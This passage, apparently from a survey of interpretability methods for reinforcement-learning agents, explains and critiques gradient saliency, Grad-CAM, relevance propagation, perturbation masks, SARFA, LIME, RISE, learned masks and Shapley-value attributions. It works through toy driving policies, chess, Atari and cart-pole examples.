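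Liu and Liu's main model has attention layers and also layers that compress everything read so far into a recurrent state of fixed size, similar to an LSTM's memory. To measure how much this state can carry, they ran the model on a filing with the risk paragraph, then replaced the state with one from an otherwise identical filing without it. This removed about two thirds of the paragraph's effect on the recommendation, although the attention layers could still read the paragraph. The reverse swap produced 44% of the effect in a filing without the paragraph. The shares for the recurrent state and for attention add up to more than 100% because each route passes information to the other.

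Their model runs the two routes side by side, whereas the Atari agent's information passes through attention before it reaches the LSTM, so the proportions won't apply to the Atari agent. The same experiment would still work, though. One could play the agent through two different histories that end in the same frame, swap the LSTM states, and see whether the action follows the frame or the memory.

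## How are importance scores computed from gradients and perturbations?

A feature-importance score measures how much one part of the input contributed to a chosen output. It can be computed for almost any policy, whereas an attention map requires a policy with an attention layer. Some methods compute the scores by working backwards from the output through the network's internals. Others change the input and record how the output responds, which usually takes more computation but only requires querying the policy. When the input is an image, researchers draw the scores over it as a heat map, called a saliency map.

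### The gradient of an action's score

An agent's network usually computes one number for each action. In some agents this number is the action's estimated value, $Q(s,a)$. In others it is a logit, which softmax turns into a probability. The gradient of the chosen action's number with respect to an input measures how fast that number would change if the input changed slightly.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a straight-line approximation. Near a particular state $s_0$, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs, and the gradient supplies the weights:

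$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{\top} s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Each pixel's entry in $w$ is its score. A single backward pass through the network gives the scores for all pixels, so the method takes little compute, but it requires gradient access and a differentiable policy. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) points out that the method can't be used on the chess engine Stockfish, which isn't fully differentiable.

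A gradient describes only very small changes. This matters for policy A, which brakes for an obstacle or a red light. Let $o$ be 1 if there is an obstacle and $l$ be 1 if the light is red, and suppose a small network computes

$$y = o + l - \max(0,\; o + l - 1)$$

and brakes if $y$ is above 0.5. With both signals present, $y = 1$ and the gradient is 0 for both inputs, because a small change in either one changes the last term by as much as it changes the first two. The gradient therefore gives no importance to either of the two signals that call for the stop.

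A simpler network could compute $y = o + l$ and also brake above 0.5. It takes the same action in all four cases, but its gradient with respect to each signal is 1. So two networks that behave identically can have quite different gradient maps.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) also object, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unlike any realistic image. The gradient shows which tiny change would raise the output most, but that change may have no physical meaning, and the resulting maps are often hard to read.

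### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Two popular methods get more readable maps by using the structure of particular layers. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for image networks, relies on convolutional layers. Each filter in such a layer produces a feature map, which is a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. Let $A^k$ be the feature map of filter $k$, with $Z$ cells, and let $y^a$ be the score of action $a$ before softmax. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map and uses the averages to add the maps together:

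$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^a}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^a = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^a A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one filter responds to obstacles and has an average gradient of 0.5 for braking, while another responds to clear road and has an average gradient of −0.3. A cell where only the obstacle filter responds, with strength 2, gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1. A cell where only the clear-road filter responds, also with strength 2, gets −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, which taking the maximum with 0 changes to 0. The map therefore shows only evidence for the action. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

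Because of the averaging, each filter gets one weight for the whole image, so Grad-CAM can't show that a ball matters near the paddle but not at the far end of the screen. The maps are also coarse. In the image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last convolutional layer was a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Game-playing networks can have much smaller grids. The Atari agents in Greydanus and colleagues' study reduce an 80 by 80 pixel image to a 5 by 5 grid, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map from that layer would cover a square 16 pixels wide.

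Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the Pong study in the previous section, passes the output score back to the pixels as "relevance". Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give a formula for each step. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, neuron $i$ receives this share of the relevance $R_k$:

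$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. Total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

More than one set of scores can satisfy this conservation rule. In the first network for policy A, with both signals present, the output is $1 + 1 - 1$. The obstacle and the light each start with a relevance of 1, and the unit that computes $\max(0, o + l - 1)$ passes back its relevance of −1. If the constant −1 inside that unit counts as an input, the three inputs sum to 1, and the obstacle and the light each receive −1. Both end up with 0, and the constant gets all the relevance for braking. If the constant doesn't count, the two signals sum to 2 and each receives −0.5, so both end up with 0.5. Both sets of scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that decompositions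 satisfying their rule are not unique and may not be meaningful, and they present the method as a set of constraints, not as one algorithm.

Implementations also need a way to handle contributions to a neuron that nearly cancel out. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so the formula splits a relevance of 1 into shares of 30 and −29. A common remedy is to increase the size of the denominator by a small number $\varepsilon$. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks that classify tissue images, uses $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. In the example, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives more sensible shares of about 2.7 and −2.6, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost.

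Relevance propagation needs the network's weights and activations, and a rule for each type of layer. It does not need derivatives, and Bach and colleagues note that it can handle activation functions that aren't differentiable.

### Comparing maps during training

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) used both methods to study how curiosity affects what agents respond to. A curiosity-driven agent receives a bonus reward for reaching states it can't yet predict well. Pandev trained five agents for a million steps each on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. Three had a curiosity bonus, and the other two were a standard deep Q-network (DQN) and an agent trained with the PPO algorithm. Pandev drew Grad-CAM and relevance maps at the start and after 100,000, 500,000, 800,000 and 995,000 steps.

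Pandev concludes that curiosity leads to broader and more structured attention, where "attention" means what these maps highlight. Pandev mainly compares the DQN with an agent that has an Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which gives a bonus that grows with the error in its predictions. During training, the ICM agent's maps came to highlight platform edges and items to collect, while the DQN's maps remained noisy.

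This conclusion rests largely on visual inspection, which Pandev describes as a qualitative comparison. The paper introduces measures of how widely an agent's attention spreads and how fast it changes, but its results table gives no values for either. The table does report Grad-CAM coverage, which ranges from 28.1% for the DQN to 37.6% for the ICM agent, but it gives only one figure per agent and no variation across training runs. The descriptions are also hard to reconcile, because Pandev calls the DQN's saliency narrower than that of the curious agents in the introduction but broad in the results.

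The DQN also earned little reward throughout training. Its maps may look unfocused because it barely learned the game rather than because it lacked curiosity. Pandev did not test whether hiding the highlighted platforms would change the agents' actions, so the maps are only tentative evidence of what changed during training.

### Blurring part of the picture

Changing the input is a more direct way to find out what affects an action. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region of an Atari frame and measure how much the policy's output changes. For a region centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

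$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M) + A(I_t) \odot M$$

where $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 at the centre of the region and fades to 0 around it, so the blur has no sharp edge. If the ball in Pong is in the region, the blur smears it out and makes its position less certain.

The agents in this study have both a policy and a value estimate, and each gets its own score:

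$$S_{\pi} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2, \qquad S_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, $V$ is the value estimate, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one blurred. The researchers blur every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 frame requires 256 altered frames at every time step. The method needs no gradients, but a query must return the logits and the value estimate, not only the chosen action.

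The two scores can differ in useful ways. In Space Invaders, the policy score was high on an alien while the agent was taking aim, and the value score became high on the same alien once the agent had fired and a reward was near. The maps also helped diagnose agents that played badly. In Ms Pacman, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

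Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did. But if a policy has four actions and a blur raises each logit by 1, $S_\pi$ is 2, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. A region can therefore get a high policy score without affecting the policy. The score also combines the changes for all actions, so it doesn't show which action a region made more likely.

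### Removing objects and isolating one action

Iyer and colleagues score whole objects, since a person can make more sense of "the ghost" than of a cloud of pixels. Their program finds the objects by comparing the frame with small template pictures. It then paints over one object $O$ with the background colour, which gives an altered state $s_O$, and records the change in the chosen action's value:

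$$w_O = Q(s,a) - Q(s_O,a)$$

The score is positive if the agent's estimated return is higher with the object in the frame than without it, and negative if it is lower. The method needs action values for the original and altered frames, as well as a template for every kind of object.

Puri and colleagues argue that an object can change the value of an action without being a reason to choose it. In one of their chess positions, Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so the queen gets a high score. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is designed to keep only the effects that are specific to the chosen action $\hat a$.

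SARFA first applies softmax to the action values and measures how far the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed, which turns the state $s$ into $s'$:

$$p_s = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p_s - p_{s'}$$

Here $p_s$ is the chosen action's share in state $s$, and the sum runs over all actions $b$.

If removing White's queen lowers every value equally, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is 0. SARFA then applies softmax to the other actions alone, which gives shares $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how much these have changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are the same. The final score combines the two results:

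$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\Vert\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

This is a harmonic mean, which is low if either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low. So a feature scores highly if removing it makes the chosen action less attractive without changing how the other actions compare with each other. SARFA only needs to query the agent for the values of all the actions, so it works on Stockfish.

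A driving example shows a drawback of the second condition. A self-driving bus approaches a bus stop, and there is an obstacle in its lane. The bus can brake, steer left or drive on. These actions have made-up values of 2, 1 and −2, respectively, and the bus brakes.

| Feature removed | Values afterwards (brake, left, drive on) | Object score | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
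| A nearby destination, which adds 1 to every value | 1, 0, −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bus stop | 0, 1, −2 | 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| The obstacle | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

SARFA correctly ignores the destination, while object masking does not. But without the obstacle the bus would have driven on, so the obstacle is as necessary to the braking as the bus stop is. Object masking gives the obstacle a score of 0, because the value of braking is 2 with or without it. SARFA scores the obstacle much lower than the bus stop, because the obstacle leads to braking by reducing the value of driving on, and SARFA lowers an object's score for its effects on other actions.

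Puri and colleagues want this behaviour. In their chess position, removing a black pawn would make another move by the bishop better, and they consider the pawn irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. Yet the pawn helps explain why the bishop went to one square and not the other. This seems a serious limitation for driving, where the point of braking is often to avoid what would happen otherwise.

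SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would change the softmax shares, and therefore the scores, even though the same action would still have the highest value.

### When either signal is enough

Blurring, object masking and SARFA all remove one feature at a time. This fails completely on policy A when there is an obstacle ahead and the light is red.

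| Signals left in the input | Action | Change in braking probability |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and red light | brakes | – |
| Obstacle only | brakes | 0 |
| Red light only | brakes | 0 |
| Neither | drives on | −1 |

Both signals get a score of 0, although together they fully determine the action. Someone who trusted these scores would conclude that the car's braking doesn't depend on anything it observes. Puri and colleagues list this kind of problem among the limitations of SARFA, which scores each feature independently. They warn that ignoring dependencies between features may produce incorrect maps.

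The failure may affect real agents too. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, their agent's map was bright on the agent's own paddle but showed very little on the ball. They explain that the ball moves predictably, so the agent has little need to look at it in every frame. But they blurred only the latest frame, and the agent's memory still held information from earlier ones. If the memory and the current frame can each supply the ball's position, hiding one of them changes little. A dark ball in the map therefore shows only that the agent can manage without the latest view of the ball, not that it ignores the ball.

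The researchers also tested the memory itself by shrinking its contents by 1%, which requires access to the network's internals. In Pong and Breakout, the change had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but they caution that any disturbance might have a large effect at that moment.

One remedy is to remove several features together, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so an image with 256 regions has too many to test. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) test a random sample of combinations instead. Both were originally developed to explain classifiers, and *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to game-playing agents.

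RISE covers the image with many random masks and records the output $f$ for each. If $M_n$ is the $n$th of $N$ masks, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, and each pixel is visible with probability $p$, then the score of pixel $i$ is in essence the average output when that pixel is visible:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(s \odot M_n)\, M_{n,i}$$

With policy A, suppose each signal is visible half the time. The car always brakes when either signal is visible, so both score 1. A billboard that has no effect on the policy would score 0.75, because that is how often the car brakes overall. RISE therefore detects both signals, but its scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

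LIME also hides random combinations of features, usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with more weight $\kappa$ on the samples closest to the original input:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_n \kappa(z_n)\Big(f(z_n) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{n,i}\Big)^2$$

Here $z_{n,i}$ is 1 if feature $i$ is visible in sample $n$, and the coefficients $\beta_i$ are the importance scores. If all four combinations in policy A count equally, both signals get a coefficient of 0.5. If only samples with at most one hidden signal count, the car brakes in all of them, so both coefficients are 0 again. Whether LIME assigns any importance to the two signals therefore depends on which samples are defined as "close".

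LIME and RISE require only queries to the policy, but many of them, and their scores can differ between runs because the masks are random. Shapley values handle redundant features more systematically by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed.

### Training a network to hide what doesn't matter

Another approach is to train a second network that hides as much of the image as possible without changing the policy's action. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) state the two aims as

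$$\pi\big(f_\theta(s) \odot s\big) \approx \pi(s), \qquad \min_\theta \lVert f_\theta(s) \rVert_1$$

where $f_\theta(s)$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The first aim keeps the action the same, and the second keeps the visible area small. Their mask network reuses the part of the agent that extracts features from the image. The researchers freeze the agent and train only the part that turns these features into a mask, so they need access to the agent's internals both to train the masks and to produce them.

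VisionMask, by Zuo and colleagues, uses a separate network that produces one mask for each possible action. During training, the system creates one picture showing only the region inside the mask and another showing only the rest. The mask network is trained to make the policy choose the original action from the first picture and be as uncertain as possible about the second. Other terms in the training objective keep the masks small and smooth.

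VisionMask trains a mask network while keeping the policy fixed. Training requires gradient access to the policy because gradients must pass through it to reach the mask network. After training, one pass through the mask network produces an explanation without that access. Zuo and colleagues describe VisionMask as working with any agent that maps images to actions. It does work with that range of networks, but querying the agent is not enough to train the mask network.

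Learning a mask can take many pixels into account together, which removing one region at a time can't do. But with policy A, the mask would probably show only one of the two signals. Either the obstacle or the red light alone is enough to keep the car braking, so the smallest mask contains just one of them, and the two aims don't determine which. VisionMask's uncertainty term wouldn't solve this. The policy is certain to brake if the rest of the picture contains the other signal and certain to drive on if it contains neither, and the term penalises both kinds of certainty equally.

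The mask might also work because the policy responds to its outline or to an odd combination of leftover pixels, since the mask's network learns to produce whatever picture leads the policy to the right action. Zuo and colleagues report that the masked picture led to the original action in 91% to 98% of test frames across four games, but they hid pixels in the same way as in training, so this result doesn't rule out that possibility.

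### What replaces the hidden feature?

Hiding a feature in an image requires replacing it with something else, because no pixel value means "no information". The policy therefore responds to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original.

| Replacement | What it does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | Covers the region with one colour | Adds edges and a colour that the policy may respond to |
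| Zero | Usually turns pixels black | Zero may have a meaning, such as "no obstacle" |
| Blur | Smears details into their surroundings | Leaves large areas of one colour almost unchanged |
| Background colour | Makes an object seem to disappear | Works only if the background is simple and known |

Greydanus and colleagues reject grey squares for the reason in the table, and give the example of a classifier that becomes more confident that it sees an elephant when a grey square is added. Their blur avoids sharp edges, but it removes position and detail better than it removes colour. If a red light fills a large part of the picture, its middle stays just as red after blurring, so a policy that responds to the colour will still brake. Shi and colleagues criticise blurring because it produces coarse maps, and filling with a constant colour because it adds unwanted information. But their own method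 multiplies hidden pixels by a number near 0, which in an ordinary image moves them towards black, a constant colour.

Zuo and colleagues chose a constant replacement value after their experiments showed that the agents were sensitive to zeros and to blurring, and they used different constants for different games. This is a sensible way to get a working system, but it also shows that the replacement affects the results, so two maps of the same policy may disagree only because they were made with different replacements.

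Policy A shows how much the scores can depend on the replacement value. Suppose the road is clear and the light is green, so both inputs are 0 and the car drives on. Replacing either input with 0 changes nothing, so both get a score of 0. Replacing either with 1 makes the car brake, so both get the highest possible score. With zeros, the method can't detect that the car drives on because the road is clear. Puri and colleagues describe the same limitation in chess, where SARFA removes pieces but never adds them, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. They suggest adding pieces as future work.

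Some replacements also create situations that can't occur. Removing a king leaves an illegal chess position, so Puri and colleagues leave the kings in place. They note that removing the paddle in Pong would cause a similar problem. For policy B, which brakes only for obstacles, removing the obstacle leaves a red light over an empty road, a combination that never appears in its logs. The toy policy has a fixed rule for that case and drives on. A trained network's response to such an off-distribution input might be weak evidence of why it brakes on a real road.

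## Is the score explaining the action, the return or the value estimate?

Removing one feature at a time gave both signals a score of 0 when policy A brakes for an obstacle and a red light together. Shapley values avoid this by averaging what each feature adds across every order in which the features can be revealed. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the result of a joint effort among the players. For a policy, that result can be the probability of the action, the return the agent collects or the agent's estimate of that return, and the same feature can get a different score in each case.

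### How Shapley values divide the credit

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties have a majority, so if the parties join a coalition one by one in random order, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party joins second in a third of the orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

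The general formula needs a characteristic function $v$, which gives the result for every subset of players. For a policy, the players are the $n$ features of the observation, and $v(C)$ is the result when only the features in $C$ are known. If $F$ is the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

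The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. With two features there are two orderings, so a feature's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference in $v$ between knowing every feature and knowing none. Two features that always add the same amount get the same score, and a feature that never adds anything gets 0. If a game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. These conditions guarantee a fair division of $v$, but researchers still have to choose $v$ on other grounds.

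A policy has no output for half an observation, so the explainer has to define one. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action probabilities over the situations it meets that match the known features:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

They prove that this rule comes closest to the original policy in mean squared error among all rules that use only those features. Policy A's two signals are independent and each is present half the time, so the braking probability is 0.75 when neither signal is known.

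| Situation | Nothing known | Only obstacle signal known | Only light known | Both known | Obstacle signal's score | Light's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, red light | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Obstacle, green light | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Clear road, green light | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

In the second row, for example, the obstacle adds 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if it is added first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it is added second, for an average of 0.375. The light gets a negative score because a green light makes braking less likely, although the car brakes anyway. The last row shows that the car drives on because the road is clear and the light is green. Replacing inputs with zeros could not reveal this.

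The scores in the first row are low because policy A brakes so often that two reasons to brake add little to the baseline. If each signal were present only a tenth of the time, the baseline would fall to 0.19 and each signal would get 0.405, even though the action and the rule would be the same. A Shapley value therefore depends on both the policy and the roads it drives on, so an engineer who compares scores from two cities may be measuring a difference in traffic.

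### One road sign, three scores

The table above divides the probability of an action. To explain the return instead, Beechey and colleagues let the agent act on partial information whenever it is in the state under study and follow its usual policy everywhere else. The characteristic function is then the expected return. To explain a value estimate, they average the estimates over all states that match the known features, without changing how the agent acts.

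They compare explanations of the action, the return and the value estimate using the car that follows road signs. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the destination gives 10. At the first junction, where both routes are equally long, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second, where a wrong turn ends the trip, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so the two always get equal scores.

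| Junction | Score for the turn taken | Score for the return | Score for the estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn at random. Half its trips would return 9 and the other half −1, for an average of 4, so the sign adds 5 to the average return and each part gets 2.5. At the first junction, the estimate gets a negative score only because the expected return from there, 8, is below the two junctions' average of 8.5.

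The third kind of score is easy to misread. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a small grid in which the best action is always North. The penalties and rewards are the same as in the car example. The agent starts in one of the two squares in the bottom row, and its expected return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. It observes its coordinates $x$ and $y$, and state 1 is the square with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$.

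If neither coordinate is known, the predicted return is the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9, or 8.5. Knowing that $y = 1$ lowers it to 8, a change of −0.5. If $x$ is known first, the prediction is still 8.5, because that column contains one square worth 8 and one worth 9. Learning $y$ then changes it by −0.5 as well, so $y$ has a Shapley value of −0.5.

The agent goes North whatever it observes, so observing $y$ affects neither its action nor its return. An engineer might misread the score as showing that observing $y$ harms the agent, but it only means that someone predicting the return would lower the prediction after learning $y$. Value estimates assume that the agent will go on observing every feature, so averaging them doesn't show what the agent would do without one. According to Beechey and colleagues, several earlier studies had applied Shapley values to value functions to try to explain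 agents, without working out what the scores meant.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a feature that affects the return because its score for the value estimate is 0. In noughts and crosses, an optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is 0 in every position. All nine squares therefore get a score of 0 for the estimate, even when the agent will lose unless it blocks a line. When Beechey and colleagues explain the return instead, the opponent's two marks in that line get the highest scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

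Scores for the action can also mislead about performance. In one state from another of their grids, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to the return. Knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely, which cancels its advantage. In a game where a taxi must fetch a passenger, knowing the destination before the pick-up has a negative score for the return, because a taxi that knows the destination but not where the passenger is becomes more likely to drive to the destination without the passenger.

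Explaining the action therefore suits someone who wants to know why a car braked, while explaining the return suits someone deciding which sensor to improve. For the second purpose, Beechey and colleagues also compute global scores by hiding a feature in every state rather than in one. In one grid, the global scores are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. Recorded actions can be enough to estimate scores for behaviour, but scores for the return usually need a simulator, because the agent must act without information it normally has.

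### Should an unused feature get credit?

The scores so far are conditional, meaning that they fill in the missing features from situations that match the known ones. An interventional score, which Beechey and colleagues call "marginal", draws the missing features from the record without regard to the known ones, and so breaks any correlation between the two.

The two scores are the same for policy A because its signals are independent. In policy B's logs, obstacles and red lights always appear together. Suppose both are present in half the records and neither is present in the rest. When both are present, the two methods give the following results.

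| Missing signal drawn from | Nothing known | Only obstacle signal known | Only light known | Both known | Obstacle signal's score | Light's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All records | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The conditional score gives the light half the credit, although the policy ignores it. This score measures how much each signal helps to predict braking, and in the log a red light predicts braking perfectly. A different policy that braked only for red lights would produce the same log and, because the method uses only logs, would get the same scores.

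The light's interventional score is correctly 0, but computing it requires querying the policy about a red light on a clear road. That input is outside the training distribution, so a trained network might respond arbitrarily.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional score for this reason, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. Other researchers they cite prefer the interventional score because it gives unused features no credit. Beechey and colleagues consider this a small advantage in practice, because a trained network usually makes at least some use of every input.

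The argument about trained networks seems weak. If a network depended very slightly on the light, the light would still get a conditional score of about 0.25, so the problem isn't limited to features that the network ignores completely. The argument about impossible states is better, but a red light on an empty road is merely absent from the log, and a safety engineer would want to test that case. By contrast, a state in which a car's recorded path contradicts its speed can't occur, and the policy's response to it would show little about how the policy drives. The choice therefore depends on whether the missing combinations are rare or impossible, which can't be determined from the log alone.

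Many published scores are interventional by default. Beechey and colleagues reported in 2023 that SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, offered only approximations that assume independent features. Earlier studies that applied SHAP to policies therefore made the same assumption.

### The cost of exact scores

An exact calculation needs the value of every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The highway simulator's 25 inputs have more than 33 million subsets. Computing each subset's value also requires averaging over states. Beechey and colleagues' largest exact example is a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as near the limit of what is feasible.

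Sampling takes less computation. The researcher draws a random order of the features and fills in the unknown ones twice, once with feature $i$ known and once without it. The difference between the two outputs is one sample, and the average of many samples approaches the Shapley value. For policy A, with both signals present, the obstacle's sample is 1 an eighth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average tends to 0.125. After 100 samples, the standard error is still about 0.03, a quarter of the score. Explaining a return also requires estimating two expected returns for each sample, which may take many simulated episodes.

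Sampling has to start again for every new state and whenever training changes the policy. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train networks to produce the scores. One network receives observations with random features blanked out and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states look the same once some features are missing, so the network's best prediction is the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is the conditional characteristic function. A second network learns to output the Shapley values, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total.

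Beechey and Şimşek prove that the scores are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. In practice, training may not find it, and the guarantee covers only states that the policy visits. The networks learn the conditional score, so even perfect training would give policy B's light a score of 0.25.

### From scores to a readable policy

A Shapley value explains a single decision, and a person who reads thousands of them may still not understand the policy. SILVER, a method Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to build a simple rule that imitates the whole policy. It computes a list of Shapley values for each of many states and sorts the lists into clusters, one for each action. It then looks for states on the boundary between two clusters, where the policy should be close to switching actions, and fits a formula to those states.

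Policy A shows why this can work. Its three braking situations have the score pairs (0.125, 0.125), (0.375, −0.125) and (−0.125, 0.375), and driving on has (−0.375, −0.375). Grouping the four pairs into the two tightest clusters separates braking from driving on.

*ReShap* (2026), which proposes a rival method, includes the formulas that SILVER produced for three agents balancing a pole on a cart. For the DQN agent, the boundary is where this function equals 0:

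$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their velocities. The sign of $f$ determines which way to push the cart. If the cart is stationary at the centre and the pole is tilted by 0.1 radians but not moving, $f$ is −0.127. If the pole is already swinging back at 0.15 radians per second, $f$ becomes 0.023 and the push reverses. The formula for an agent trained with PPO has a weight of only −0.193 on the cart's position, so that agent seems to do less to keep the cart near the centre.

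This approach is much harder to use with more than two actions, because a state may lie close to several clusters and its scores no longer indicate which action it belongs to. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) solves this by labeling each boundary state with the action the original policy chooses there. Qian and Zhao then fit decision trees and two kinds of regression. They tested the method on two Atari games, MsPacman (9 actions) and RoadRunner (18 actions).

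The resulting rules are simple in form but not easy to understand. The inputs are 16 numerical features from a convolutional network, and one tree begins by checking whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that these features have no clear meaning. Their linear regression also wrongly treats the action numbers as quantities. In one example it outputs 6.37, which they round down to action 6, but action 6 isn't between actions 5 and 7 in any useful sense. Beechey and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that adding up discrete actions is meaningless.

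The simple rules also don't always behave like the policies they were meant to explain. In RoadRunner, a decision tree earned more reward than the DQN it imitated but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states, so it explains the DQN poorly even if it is a good policy. In MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with its PPO agent 82.9% of the time and still played badly, presumably because some of the remaining disagreements greatly reduced its reward.

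### Keeping the reward instead of the action

The learned masks in the previous section preserve the agent's action. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that masks should preserve the reward instead, because agents learn to earn rewards, not to reproduce particular actions. If a car can avoid a collision by steering left by either 0.12 or 0.15, the difference hardly matters, but a mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may highlight details irrelevant to avoiding the collision.

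A simulator's reward usually has no usable gradient, so Yang and colleagues train the mask network by reinforcement learning. From the same state, they compare the reward for the policy's usual action with the reward for its action on the masked image. They penalise the mask network for any difference between the two rewards and for leaving too much of the image visible. This requires access to the simulator and the network's internals.

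They tested several kinds of mask by letting policies play Atari games with only the masked images as input.

| Game | Reward-preserving mask | Action-preserving mask | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The two learned masks performed about equally well here, but they differed in Duckietown, a driving simulator. The action-preserving mask highlighted the white lines on both sides of the lane and the yellow line in the middle, while the reward-preserving mask usually highlighted only the right white line. Yang and colleagues removed the lines from the road one at a time. The policy's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line and dropped sharply without the right one.

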